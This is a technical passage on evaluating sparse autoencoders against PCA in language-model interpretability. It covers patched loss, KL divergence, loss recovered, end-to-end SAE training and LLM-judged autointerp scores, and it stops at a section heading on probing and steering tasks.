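PCA has a ninth of the squared error but raises the loss more than five times as much. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) explains this by treating a direction's importance as its variance times the model's sensitivity to it, whereas PCA measures only the variance. Here the product is 0.09 for the first coordinate and 0.5 for the second, so keeping the second raises the loss less.

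A small error e changes the model's output distribution by approximately ½eᵀFe, where F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the output responds to changes in each direction. Squared error is eᵀe. The two always rank errors in the same order only if F is a multiple of the identity matrix, meaning that the model is equally sensitive to changes in every direction.

*Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) tests this condition directly. The experimenters moved activations by 5% of their median length and measured the change in the output in nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms. Moving them along the eight directions with the largest Fisher values changed the output by 6.0 nats on average. Moving them along the eight directions with the most variance changed it by 0.12 nats, a fifth of the effect of moving them in random directions.

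The evidence in *Variance Is Not Importance* is harder to interpret. In Mistral, the 128 directions with the most variance overlapped by only 4% with the 128 that best linked a middle layer to the last one. Two random sets of 128 directions in Mistral 7B's 4,096-dimensional activations would overlap by about 3%. However, canonical correlation analysis, which found the second set, ignores variance by design, so a low overlap is not surprising. The paper also reports that GPT-2's sensitivity is roughly uniform across all 768 dimensions. If that were true of every direction, importance would be proportional to variance and PCA would choose well. The sensitivity may look uniform because the test moved one coordinate at a time, and single coordinates can all look equally sensitive even when certain combinations matter far more.

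*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) found that the direction associated with the predicted token was nearly perpendicular to the directions of greatest variance in ten instruction-tuned models. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular in a space of thousands of dimensions.

### Patched loss, KL divergence and loss recovered

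Patched loss, or *patched cross-entropy*, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the patched model gives to the actual next token. The loss increase is the patched loss minus the intact model's loss.

*KL divergence* compares the whole output distribution before and after the replacement. If the intact model gives token v the probability p(v) and the patched model gives it q(v), then

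KL(p‖q) = Σᵥ p(v) ln(p(v)/q(v)).

Cross-entropy can miss large changes that KL detects. Suppose the intact model gives the correct token a probability of 0.2 and two other tokens 0.7 and 0.1, and the reconstruction swaps the probabilities of those two. The loss is 1.61 nats in both cases, but the KL divergence is 1.17 nats. Cross-entropy can also improve by chance when a reconstruction changes the model's predictions. KL is therefore the better measure of faithfulness to the model, while patched loss measures how well the patched model predicts text. KL also depends on the order of its arguments. With p = (0.9, 0.1) and q = (0.5, 0.5), KL(p‖q) is 0.37 nats and KL(q‖p) is 0.51 nats, so KL results from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same order.

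*Loss recovered* puts the patched loss on a scale set by an *ablation*, which removes the activation's information altogether:

loss recovered = (ablated loss − patched loss) / (ablated loss − intact loss).

SAEBench (Karvonen et al.) uses zero ablation, which replaces the activation with a vector of zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with the average activation. For example, a model with an intact loss of 3.0 might have a loss of 12.0 under zero ablation and 5.0 under mean ablation.

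| Patched loss | Loss increase | Loss recovered, zero ablation | Loss recovered, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 0.3 | 0.967 | 0.85 |
| 3.6 | 0.6 | 0.933 | 0.70 |

The second reconstruction raises the model's loss twice as much as the first, but their scores differ by only 0.033 when zero ablation is the baseline. Changing the ablation can't change how methods rank at one layer of one model, because every method's loss increase is divided by the same number.

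The choice of ablation can change the order of reconstructions from different layers, though. Suppose another layer of this model has a loss of 8.0 under zero ablation and 6.0 under mean ablation, and an SAE there has a patched loss of 3.4. With zero ablation it scores 0.92, below the 0.967 of the first layer's better reconstruction. With mean ablation it scores 0.867, above that reconstruction's 0.85. The same problem affects comparisons between models. The choice can also reorder two methods when a researcher averages their scores over several layers, because it determines how much weight each layer gets.

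Mean ablation is the more natural zero point for comparisons with PCA, because a PCA reconstruction with no components is the mean activation. It would score 0, just as it explains none of the variance. With zero ablation, it would score 0.78 in the example. Reporting the intact, ablated and patched losses alongside the score lets readers recalculate it with another ablation.

### Converting loss into training compute

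Even a loss increase in nats doesn't show whether the damage is large in practice. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, proposed converting the increase into pretraining compute. Loss falls fairly predictably as training compute grows, so the experimenter can estimate how much compute would train a model with the same loss as the patched one.

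"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" describes an SAE with 16 million latents, trained on a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. When the SAE's reconstructions replaced that layer's activations, GPT-4's loss rose to that of a language model trained with only 10% of its pretraining compute, even though the loss recovered was 98.2% relative to zero ablation.

The conversion also separates the two reconstructions in the table more clearly. If each doubling of compute lowers the loss by 0.1 in this range, a loss increase of 0.3 corresponds to three halvings, or 12.5% of the original compute, and an increase of 0.6 corresponds to 1.6%. The conversion needs a known curve of loss against compute for models of the same family, and small errors in its slope change the result a lot. A patched model may also make different mistakes from a smaller model with the same loss. Within one model,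 the conversion doesn't change how methods rank.

### When squared error is a good substitute

Squared error takes much less compute to measure than patched loss, and in some comparisons it tracks patched loss well. Gao and colleagues found a clean power-law relationship between squared error and both KL and the loss increase when they kept L0 fixed and varied only the SAE's width.

The relationship between squared error and patched loss differed between kinds of SAE. In GPT-2 at an L0 of 128, TopK SAEs had a lower patched loss than other designs with the same squared error. The relationship also did not hold when k was changed after training. Using many more latents than in training raised the squared error substantially but had a milder effect on the patched loss. If squared error is an unreliable guide to patched loss even between SAE designs, there is less reason to trust it between SAEs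 and PCA, because they make different kinds of errors. Fixed PCA always loses the same low-variance directions, while an SAE's errors can point in different directions for each token.

A low patched loss doesn't show that an SAE has learned meaningful directions either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAEs whose dictionary directions stayed close to their random starting values nearly matched fully trained ReLU SAEs on patched cross-entropy and KL, and sometimes did better.

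### The dispute over SAE errors

In 2024, Wes Gurnee reported that SAE errors were more harmful than random errors of the same size. He tested SAEs for the residual stream of GPT-2 Small on about 2 million tokens. For each activation, he measured the distance to its SAE reconstruction and chose a random point at the same distance. He then ran the model with each of the two in place of the activation. The reconstructions raised KL by 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points, depending on the layer.

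Gurnee ruled out two simple explanations. SAE reconstructions are often too short, but shortening the original activation to the same length had almost no effect on KL. Errors could also have built up over a passage because he replaced every token's activation, but when he replaced only one, the reconstruction still raised KL more than twice as much as the random point. The effect was smaller for SAEs trained on attention outputs, at 0.9 to 1.7 times the random baseline. It also varied widely between tokens, with many reconstructions raising KL no more than random points did and some raising it far more.

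Gurnee himself suggested that the random baseline might be flawed. If activations vary in only 500 of 1,000 dimensions and the model ignores the other 500, half of a random error's squared length has no effect. An SAE error of the same size confined to the 500 dimensions in use would then raise KL about twice as much, even if it were otherwise random.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024) tested this explanation in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*. For one baseline, they generated pairs of artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones, and used the difference between the two as the direction of the error. For another, they used the difference between two real activations. Earlier work had used the direction from the current activation towards another one, but this partly erases the current activation, which is harmful in itself. Lee and Heimersheim confirmed that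 errors in that direction had a larger effect than errors in their new baseline directions.

Lee and Heimersheim reproduced Gurnee's result with his random baseline, but the gap between SAE errors and random errors largely disappeared with their new baselines. At layer 6, SAE reconstructions had almost the same KL as covariance-matched errors of equal length, across SAEs with different L0s. Results at other layers varied considerably, and they did not explain why. Their result suggests that SAE errors do about as much damage as random errors that follow the natural variation of activations, which is still more than random errors in all directions would cause.

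This result is in some tension with *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*. Covariance-matched errors are larger in high-variance directions, and they changed the output more than random errors did. Yet the eight directions with the most variance changed it less. The results may be compatible, because massive activations can dominate the first few components while the model remains sensitive to many directions of moderate variance. Neither experiment tests this directly.

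Other work supports the idea that SAE errors are systematic. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a linear predictor can recover about half of the error vector, and more than 90% of its length, from the original activation. The contexts that larger SAEs reconstructed poorly were also mostly the same as for smaller ones. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found that real activations sit on plateaus, where small changes have little effect on the output. Artificial activations built from SAE latents lacked these plateaus, even when they matched several statistical properties of real ones.

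Some of the loss increase is easy to remove. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, briefly trained finished SAEs on a combination of KL and squared error, using 25 million tokens. This reduced the loss increase by 20–50%. A rank-2 adjustment to the SAE's weights, which can change each weight matrix along only two directions, achieved more than half of the improvement. Several other corrections gave similar gains, but combining them added little, so they were probably fixing the same error. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes adjusting the language model to suit the SAE instead. This reduced the loss increase by 30–55%, but the SAE then describes a slightly different model from the original.

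The dispute suggests a useful control for comparisons with PCA. For each method, the experimenter can measure the KL caused by its reconstructions and by covariance-matched errors of the same length. Comparing the two shows whether a method has a high KL because its errors are large or because they point in harmful directions. The distinction matters less to someone who edits single latents and adds the reconstruction error back.

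### End-to-end SAEs

Researchers can also train an SAE from the start to preserve the model's output. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, compared three kinds of ReLU SAE on GPT-2 Small, each with 46,080 latents and an L1 penalty. The ordinary SAE minimised the squared error of the reconstructed activation. The *end-to-end* SAE minimised the KL divergence between the outputs of the intact and patched models, with no reconstruction term. The *end-to-end with downstream reconstruction* SAE also minimised the squared error of the activations in later layers. The language model's weights stayed fixed.

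The table shows the loss increase for SAEs with similar L0s, with the L0 in brackets.

| Layer | Ordinary SAE | End-to-end SAE | End-to-end with downstream reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.101 (18.4) | 0.043 (18.6) | 0.039 (17.9) |
| 6 | 0.228 (42.8) | 0.099 (39.7) | 0.124 (36.8) |
| 10 | 0.202 (74.9) | 0.131 (62.3) | 0.144 (70.2) |

The end-to-end SAE's loss increase was about 43% of the ordinary SAE's in layers 2 and 6, and 65% in layer 10. The difference is just as large when the two are compared at equal loss. To reach a loss increase of about 0.145 in layer 6, the ordinary SAE needed 69 active latents per token and the end-to-end SAE needed about 28. End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long, but Braun and colleagues found that giving the ordinary SAE twice the data or a wider dictionary didn't noticeably improve its results.

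An SAE trained to make the model produce the right output may still change how the later layers compute it. Braun and colleagues found that end-to-end SAEs gave similar outputs to ordinary SAEs but caused much larger errors in the activations of later layers. Two training runs also produced quite different directions, so apparently many dictionaries can give the same predictions. Adding the downstream term, which penalizes errors in later layers, largely solved both problems. In those layers, the resulting SAEs had almost the same squared error as ordinary ones.

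Braun and colleagues consider the objection that patched loss stops being a good measure once it becomes a training target. They argue that training on patched loss is legitimate because an explanation of a network should account for as much of its performance as possible. But patched loss is then no longer independent evidence that the SAE follows the model's own computation. Errors in later layers provide a separate check.

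Lee and Heimersheim's experiments also show that a good overall reconstruction doesn't require individual latents that strongly affect the output. They moved activations along the directions of latents that were inactive on the passage. At L0s of about 30, end-to-end latents changed the output the least of the three kinds. They point out that comparing SAEs at equal L0 may not be entirely fair, because end-to-end SAEs explain more of the model's performance at the same L0.

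Karvonen's later results suggest that a short period of end-to-end training at the end of a run gives most of the advantage. On Gemma-2-2B, he trained TopK SAEs on squared error for 475 million tokens, then on the combined objective for the last 25 million. They matched or beat SAEs trained on the combined objective for all 500 million tokens at k = 40, 80 and 160, but did worse at k = 20. At k = 160, squared error alone did about as well as full end-to-end training, so the benefit of training on the output may shrink as the number of active latents grows. In a separate test, training on KL alone gave almost the same loss on new text as the combined objective, but a much higher squared error.

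### Giving PCA the same objective

An end-to-end SAE differs from ordinary PCA in two ways that matter when they are compared on patched loss. The SAE has a sparse, learned dictionary, and it was trained on that loss. To separate the two effects, the experimenter can also give PCA an objective based on the model's output.

The simplest way is to weight each direction by the model's sensitivity before running PCA. The experimenter estimates F from the gradients of the model's output, multiplies the centred activations by F^(1/2), finds the principal components and reverses the multiplication after reconstruction. In the two-coordinate example, the weights are proportional to √0.01 and √0.5, which changes the variances from 9 and 1 to 0.09 and 0.5. PCA now keeps the second coordinate, and its patched loss falls from 3.50 to 3.09. Adding a small multiple of the identity matrix to F keeps some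 weight on squared error, as the combined objective does for SAEs.

*ESPACE* (2024), a method for compressing language models, takes a similar approach. It starts from a projection closely related to PCA, then derives others for different measures of error and allows each layer to use a different projection.

Weighted PCA uses one average sensitivity for all tokens, and the formula with F is accurate only for small errors. But fixed PCA left large errors in most of the models that Delisle and Tan tested. It is more reliable to start from the PCA directions and train them by gradient descent on the KL divergence, which Braun and colleagues used to train SAEs. Training 64 directions in GPT-2 this way adjusts about 49,000 parameters, compared with about 71 million in their SAEs.

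Adding a linear correction after the reconstruction gave Karvonen about 60% of the benefit of further training for an SAE, but it would probably help fixed PCA less. The coefficients of different principal components are uncorrelated, so a linear correction can't estimate the dropped components from the ones that remain, and PCA would have to keep different directions instead.

A full comparison would therefore include an SAE and a PCA, each trained once on squared error and once on the model's output, with all four decompositions at the same L0. If the output-trained SAE beats squared-error PCA by a wide margin but output-trained PCA by a small one, most of its advantage over squared-error PCA comes from the objective.

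There is little direct evidence on how PCA and SAEs compare on patched loss. Delisle and Tan's comparison measured FVU, and the PCA baseline in SAEBench keeps every component, so it recovers all of the loss. The closest result from 2025–2026 is in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*. In GPT-2 Small, keeping 32 principal components of the final layer raised perplexity, the exponential of the loss, from 29.3 to 269, although they held about 99% of the variance. A learned method with 32 dimensions, also trained purely for reconstruction, had a perplexity of about 362.

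Fixed PCA with 32 directions raised the loss by 2.2 nats at the final layer. Braun and colleagues' SAEs with about 40 active latents raised GPT-2's loss by 0.1 to 0.23 in layer 6. The two results come from different layers and texts, and the final layer is particularly hard for fixed PCA because the same 32 directions have to carry the information for every possible next token. Per-token PCA might do better, but the experiment did not include it.

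These results show that PCA can explain nearly all the variance and still ruin the model's predictions. They don't show a reversal like the one in the two-coordinate example, where PCA has lower squared error than another method but higher patched loss. In Delisle and Tan's data, the SAE already had the lower squared error in every model, so a reversal there would require PCA to have the lower patched loss. Measuring the patched loss of the same reconstructions would show whether it does.

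## Scoring interpretability with a language model

Squared error and patched loss measure the quality of a whole reconstruction, not whether anyone could work out what a single latent responds to. Large dictionaries have too many latents for people to check by hand, so researchers rely on autointerp scores. These scores depend heavily on the test text and, for PCA, also on the threshold above which a component counts as active.

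### The procedure

Most versions have five steps:

1. Run the model under study over a large body of text and record the coefficients of a sample of latents.
2. For each latent, collect passages on which it is active and mark the active tokens.
3. Show these passages to a language model, the *explainer*, which writes a short description of what they have in common.
4. Give the description and some new passages to a second language model, the *judge*, which predicts where the latent is active.
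5. Compare the predictions with the real activations and average the result over latents.

The versions differ mainly in what the judge predicts. In *simulation* scoring, which Steven Bills and colleagues introduced in 2023 for the neurons of GPT-2, the judge predicts how strongly the latent activates on every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual strengths. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) proposed two cheaper tests with yes-or-no answers. In *detection*, the judge decides whether a passage activates the latent. In *fuzzing*, it sees passages with some tokens highlighted and decides whether the highlighted tokens activate the latent. The table gives the paper's cost estimates, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge, and the rank correlation of each score with human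 ratings.

| Score | What the judge predicts | Cost per 100,000 latents | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Strength on each token | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |
| Detection | Whether the passage activates the latent | $588 | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | Whether the highlighted tokens are the active ones | $676 | 0.69 |

The three scores can differ for the same latent. Paulo and colleagues give the example of a latent described as "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", which scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The judge identified the highlighted verbs, but the description was too vague to predict which passages would activate the latent. Across 800 descriptions, simulation scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 with fuzzing but only 0.44 with detection.

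The score also depends on which passages the explainer sees. If it sees only the most strongly activating ones, it tends to write a narrow description. For one latent, this description covered only buffers in the sense of barriers and scored 0.74 on detection. Passages drawn from the whole range of activations produced a description that also included "buff" and "Buffy", which scored 0.93. For another latent, the wider sample hid the pattern, and the score fell from 0.89 to 0.54. On average, sampling from the whole range did slightly better.

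### The first comparison with PCA and ICA

Cunningham and colleagues were the first to use simulation scoring to compare SAEs with PCA, ICA, random directions and neurons. They took 64-token fragments from 50,000 lines of web text and rescaled each latent's activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10. GPT-4 wrote a description of each latent from five of its 20 most strongly activating fragments. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the activations on ten other fragments, five strongly activating and five random. The main test covered 150 latents per method in the residual stream of Pythia-70M, where the SAE had 1,024 latents, twice the number of dimensions in the activation vector.

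The SAE's lead was largest in the early layers and shrank towards the last layer. ICA was the best of the alternatives and did about as well as the SAE in layer 4. The neuron basis did no better than random directions. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that latents in later layers may be harder to describe from the text that activates them, because their effect on the output explains them better.

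Scores vary widely within a dictionary. The first five SAE latents in layer 1 scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. If this spread is typical, two averages, each over 150 latents, must differ by about 0.06 before the difference is clearly larger than sampling error.

Mixing strongly activating and random fragments makes the task easier. A few activations of 10 dominate the correlation, so a description can score well without predicting any of the activations of 1 or 2. When Cunningham and colleagues used only random fragments, all scores fell substantially. The SAE still beat the baselines consistently, especially in the early layers, so the ranking didn't depend on the strongly activating text.

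They regard random text as the better test in principle, but ten fragments contain only 640 tokens, so a latent active on 0.1% of tokens would on average be active on fewer than one of them. To avoid tests in which the latent never activates, their code chose random fragments in which its activation varied. This rule gives each method a different sample of "random" text. Practically every fragment qualifies for PCA, but for a sparse SAE latent the rule excludes most text, including the text on which a good description would correctly predict no activation.

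SAEs with fewer latents than the activation has dimensions scored about as well as wider ones, so the SAE's lead doesn't require an overcomplete dictionary. Cunningham and colleagues also limited PCA and ICA to a fixed number of active directions per token, equal to an SAE's average L0. The number of active directions explained only a small part of the difference.

### How the test passages change the score

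In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues used a form of detection. They gave the judge 14 passages for each latent: two with the highest activations, two sampled in proportion to activation, and ten random ones. The score is the fraction the judge classifies correctly. If none of the random passages activates the latent, a judge that always answers "no" scores 10/14, or 0.71. Paulo and colleagues used 100 activating and 100 non-activating passages, on which the same judge would score 0.50. An SAEBench score of 0.80 is about as good as a score of 0.65 on a balanced test, since both mean 30% fewer errors than always answering "no".

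The ratio of activating to non-activating passages can also change which method ranks higher. Suppose the judge correctly recognises 70% of activating passages and 90% of non-activating ones for method A, and 90% of activating passages and 80% of non-activating ones for method B. With 4 activating and 10 non-activating passages, A scores 0.84 and B scores 0.83. With equal numbers of each, A scores 0.80 and B scores 0.85.

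A chance-corrected score avoids this problem:

corrected score = (fraction of activating passages recognised) + (fraction of non-activating passages recognised) − 1.

Always answering "yes" or always answering "no" scores 0, and perfect prediction scores 1. Method A scores 0.6 and method B scores 0.7 regardless of the mix of activating and non-activating passages. With only four activating passages per latent, the first fraction is very coarse, so it is better to add up the counts over all latents before dividing.

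The score can't be computed if the test contains only one kind of passage. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) describes a version in which the judge receives only held-out passages that activate the latent and classifies whether they fit the concept. A judge that always answered yes would get 100%, so a very broad description would score well.

Some of SAEBench's random passages will activate the latent by chance. The experimenter can label these passages as activating, based on their actual activations, or as non-activating, because they were chosen at random. SAEBench describes the judge's task as predicting which sequences would activate the latent, which implies the first rule, but anyone adding a new method should confirm this in the code. The two rules give similar labels for a sparse latent but very different ones for a principal component.

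*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports that SAEBench's passages are 21 tokens long. In the earlier example for Gemma-2-2B, an SAE with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 64 activates each latent on about 0.1% of tokens on average. Per-token PCA with 64 of 2,304 components activates each component on an average of 2.8%. If activations were independent across tokens, about 2% of random passages would activate a given SAE latent, and 45% would activate a given PCA component.

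| Decomposition | Random passages that activate a latent | Always "no", labels from activations | Always "yes", labels from activations | Perfect prediction, labels from how passages were chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, k = 64 | 2% | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.99 |
| Per-token PCA, k = 64 | 45% | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| PCA with every component active | 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.29 |

The same problem affects dense SAEs. An SAE with 4,096 latents and an L0 of 640, near the dense end of SAEBench's range, activates each latent on 16% of tokens on average. On the same assumption, 97% of random passages would activate a given latent. So even when SAEs with different L0s are compared with each other, their scores can reflect the number of active passages in the test.

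Non-activating passages can also be too easy for the judge. If a latent activates on "bank" only in financial texts, the description "the word bank" is too broad. But random passages rarely contain the word, so the judge will seldom make the mistake that would reveal this. Paulo and colleagues suggest taking harder passages from texts that activate latents with similar directions. These passages would matter most for wide SAEs, whose latents are the most specific.

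### Thresholds and signs for PCA

An SAE latent is exactly zero on most tokens, so any small threshold gives nearly the same split between active and inactive tokens. A principal component is non-zero on almost every token, so the experimenter has to decide how large a coefficient counts as active.

Suppose a component has the following coefficients at the last token of eight short texts. The explainer described it as "legal language", and the judge predicts its activity from that description.

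| Text | Coefficient | Judge's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Court ruling | 9 | Active |
| Contract | 7 | Active |
| Statute | 6 | Active |
| Tax letter | 3 | Inactive |
| News report | 2 | Inactive |
| Recipe | 1 | Inactive |
| Football report | −4 | Inactive |
| Poem | −8 | Inactive |

The predictions stay the same, but the score changes with the definition of "active".

| Coefficient counts as active if | Active texts | Accuracy | Corrected score |
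|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.09 (1% of the maximum) | 6 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Above 5 | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Above 8 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Above 5 or below −5 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.75 |

SAEBench highlights tokens for the explainer if their activation exceeds 1% of the highest value among the top passages. This works for sparse latents but not for PCA components. SAEBench uses two million tokens, so if a component's coefficients follow a normal distribution, the highest will be about five standard deviations above the mean. A threshold at 1% of that would highlight 48% of tokens, and practically every 21-token passage would contain at least one active token. With a threshold at 50% of the maximum, the component would be active on 0.6% of tokens and in about 12% of passages.

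The experimenter could choose the threshold that gives PCA its highest score, but would have to choose it on separate latents or separate text. A simpler rule is to use per-token PCA, with k equal to the SAE's L0. This matches the number of latents a reader would have to interpret on each token, but each PCA component will still be active more often than an SAE latent when the SAE is wider. Raising the threshold would equalise how often they are active, but PCA would then use fewer latents per token. Each rule matches only one of these quantities, so it is worth reporting both.

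Simulation scoring needs no threshold, so it suits PCA better. But the usual scale of 0 to 10 discards negative coefficients, which a scale of −10 to 10 would keep.

Splitting each component by sign gives two latents, one active on large positive coefficients and the other on large negative ones. The component in the example might then have the descriptions "legal language" and "poetry". The experimenter can average the scores of the two halves or ask the explainer for one description of both. Reporting only the higher score favours PCA, because the higher of two noisy scores overestimates the true accuracy on average. With 14 passages and a true accuracy of 0.80 for both halves, this would add about 0.06 to the reported score. Cunningham and colleagues describe a PCA direction as active on half of the activation space, which corresponds to scoring one sign only.

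k-means avoids both difficulties, since a token either belongs to a cluster or doesn't. Detection can therefore test clusters without any change.

### Which latents to score

An SAE latent that rarely activates may not have enough activating passages to both write a description and test it. Karvonen and colleagues sampled 1,000 latents that were not dead. Paulo and colleagues found that across 10 million tokens, 30% of latents in an SAE with about 131,000 latents activated no more than 200 times, and 15% never activated. In an SAE for the same model with about 16,000 latents, around 10% activated fewer than 200 times. Requiring at least 200 activations would therefore exclude about three times as large a share of latents from the larger SAE as from the smaller one, and would exclude no principal components.

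The share of latents excluded also depends on the text. The share that never activated fell from 15% to 5% when Paulo and colleagues used 1,024-token passages, the length used in training, instead of 256-token ones. It fell to 1% when they kept the shorter passages but switched to text closer to the SAE's training data. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) reports that requiring ten activating examples removed about half of the latents sampled from an SAE for the Apertus-8B model.

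Stricter filters make the average score harder to interpret. *ScopeSAE* (2026) describes drawing 100 latents from those that meet minimum requirements for activation and number of contexts, a group it calls "interpretable features". The average score then describes only that group, not the whole dictionary. Reporting the share of latents that passed would let readers judge how much the filter matters.

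The average score can also weight latents equally or by how often they activate. Suppose a dictionary has 900 latents that each score 0.8 and activate on 0.1% of tokens, and 100 that each score 0.6 and activate on 5%. The equal-weight average is 0.78. The frequency-weighted average is 0.63, which is what someone would find on average by inspecting the latents active on random tokens. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) reports both averages for its fuzzing scores.

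PCA needs a third kind of weight, because frequency can't distinguish between components when all of them are active on every token. The first component may explain thousands of times as much variance as the last. Weighting each component by the variance it explains would show how much of the activation variance the readable components account for.

### The judge and human ratings

A weaker judge gives lower scores for the same descriptions. In Paulo and colleagues' tests, the median detection score was 0.74 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.70 with the 8-billion one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 0.72, but it did better than either Llama model on simulation. Every method in a comparison should therefore use the same judge and explainer. Who wrote the descriptions mattered less. Human descriptions of 100 latents scored about the same on detection and fuzzing as those from Claude and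 the larger Llama model, but higher on simulation.

Paulo and colleagues checked their scores against people's opinions by asking human raters how well 81 descriptions fitted 700 passages, on a four-point scale. The correlations in the first table come from this test. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) removes the description. In its *intruder detection* task, a person or model picks out the passage that doesn't belong with the others. On 56 latents, people were right 65% of the time on average, and their scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. This agreement was higher than in Paulo and colleagues' study, partly because the people and the model did the same task.

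*C²R* (2026) reports that GPT-5 mini's judgements matched people's 97.3% of the time, with a correlation of 0.74. The match rate can be this high simply because one answer is much more common than the other. If both numbers describe the same yes-or-no answers, and "yes" was equally common among the people's and the model's answers, then one of the two answers made up about 5% of each set. Always giving the more common answer would have matched people about 95% of the time, so the correlation is more informative. For each method, the correlation between GPT-5 mini's scores and GPT-5's was between 0.81 and 0.94, which suggests that the choice between these two judges made little difference to the rankings.

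All these checks used SAE latents, so they don't show whether a judge agrees with people about a principal component, whose positive and negative sides may have unrelated meanings.

Van der Ben and colleagues tested how much scores depend on the text, the sample of passages, the explainer and the wording of the description. Together these choices accounted for more of the variation than the SAE's design did. Two designs for Pythia-160M differed by 0.44 standard deviations on simulation scores but only 0.01 on fuzzing scores.

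Van der Ben and colleagues also found fuzzing unreliable, although it had the highest correlation with human ratings in Paulo and colleagues' study. They measured reliability as the share of variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between latents. When they only reworded the descriptions, this share was 0.82 and 0.93 for detection in their two models, but 0.24 and 0.27 for fuzzing. A low share doesn't necessarily mean that rewording changed the scores much, because the share is also low when all latents have similar scores. The two studies also calculated fuzzing scores differently. Until someone explains the conflict, reporting both detection and fuzzing is safer than relying on either alone.

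### SAEs beside neurons, PCA and transcoders

Paulo and colleagues compared SAEs with neurons and made the neurons sparse by keeping only the most active ones on each token. The table shows median scores on balanced tests, where random descriptions scored 0.51.

| Latents | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, SAE with 131,000 latents | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 9B, SAE with 16,000 latents | 0.73 | 0.70 |
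| Gemma 2 9B, top 32 neurons | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 9B, top 256 neurons | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SAE with 262,000 latents | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, top 32 neurons | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, top 256 neurons | 0.54 | 0.53 |

The wider Gemma SAE had an average L0 between 30 and 66 depending on the layer, so 32 neurons is a reasonable match. Keeping fewer neurons raised their scores slightly but left most of the gap. Judging from the spread of the scores, the gap in detection for Gemma is about one standard deviation, much larger than the differences van der Ben and colleagues found between SAE designs. The widths don't match, though, and the wider of the two Gemma SAEs scored higher.

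*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) compares PCA with SAEs in a study of which responses language models prefer when they act as judges. Each method supplied up to 32 latents, and the researchers counted how many had a description that passed a significance test. The best SAE had more than four times as many as PCA, so at most 7 of PCA's latents passed. PCA predicted the preferences slightly better. Limiting every method to 32 latents removes the advantage of a wide dictionary, but the result concerns preference data and may not carry over to the residual stream of a language model.

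The same scores can be used to compare SAEs with methods that have a different training objective. A *transcoder* has the same sparse structure as an SAE, but it predicts the output of a model component, usually an MLP layer, from that component's input. A *skip transcoder* adds a linear map straight from input to output. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) compared both with SAEs trained on MLP outputs.

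They used TopK in every case, with the same language model, 8 billion training tokens, number of latents and k. They also used the same explainer, judge and test of 50 activating and 50 non-activating passages. The table gives their results for k = 32.

| Model | Latents | Detection, SAE | Detection, skip transcoder | Loss increase, SAE | Loss increase, skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
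| Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 70.2% | 80.9% | 1.10% | 0.73% |
| Pythia-410M | 65,536 | 72.7% | 83.8% | 0.49% | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 131,072 | 71.7% | 79.4% | 1.50% | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 131,072 | 75.8% | 79.6% | 1.60% | 0.53% |

Skip transcoders had higher detection scores and a lower patched loss than the SAEs in all four models, and they also scored higher on fuzzing and simulation. Their linear map adds only about 1% to the parameters in Pythia-160M, so matching parameters wouldn't change this. Plain transcoders, which lack the map, scored 78.7% on detection in that model, so the map isn't the main source of the readability. But plain transcoders increased the loss by 1.23%, more than the SAEs did, so the two methods didn't preserve the model's predictions equally well even with L0 and width matched.

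Another difference is that a transcoder's latents are computed from the MLP's input, while these SAEs' latents are computed from its output. Training an SAE on the input would show whether latents computed from the input are simply easier to explain. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues had already found that SAEs for the residual stream scored slightly higher than SAEs for MLP outputs (0.83 against 0.79 on detection in Llama 3.1 8B). Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose still recommend transcoders over residual-stream SAEs for anyone who plans to train several dictionaries on one model. They argue that SAEs on nearby layers of the residual stream learn very similar latents, which wastes compute. The scores in the table don't test this recommendation, because the SAEs in it were trained on MLP outputs.

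A skip transcoder's score also leaves out its linear map, which is dense and has no descriptions. Some of the information an SAE has to encode in its latents can pass through this map instead. A comparison could give the SAE a similar advantage by letting a few principal components carry part of the reconstruction and scoring only the latents. Replacing the MLP's output with the linear map's output alone and measuring the patched loss would show how much of the skip transcoder's performance depends on its readable latents.

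## Scores from probing, editing and steering tasks

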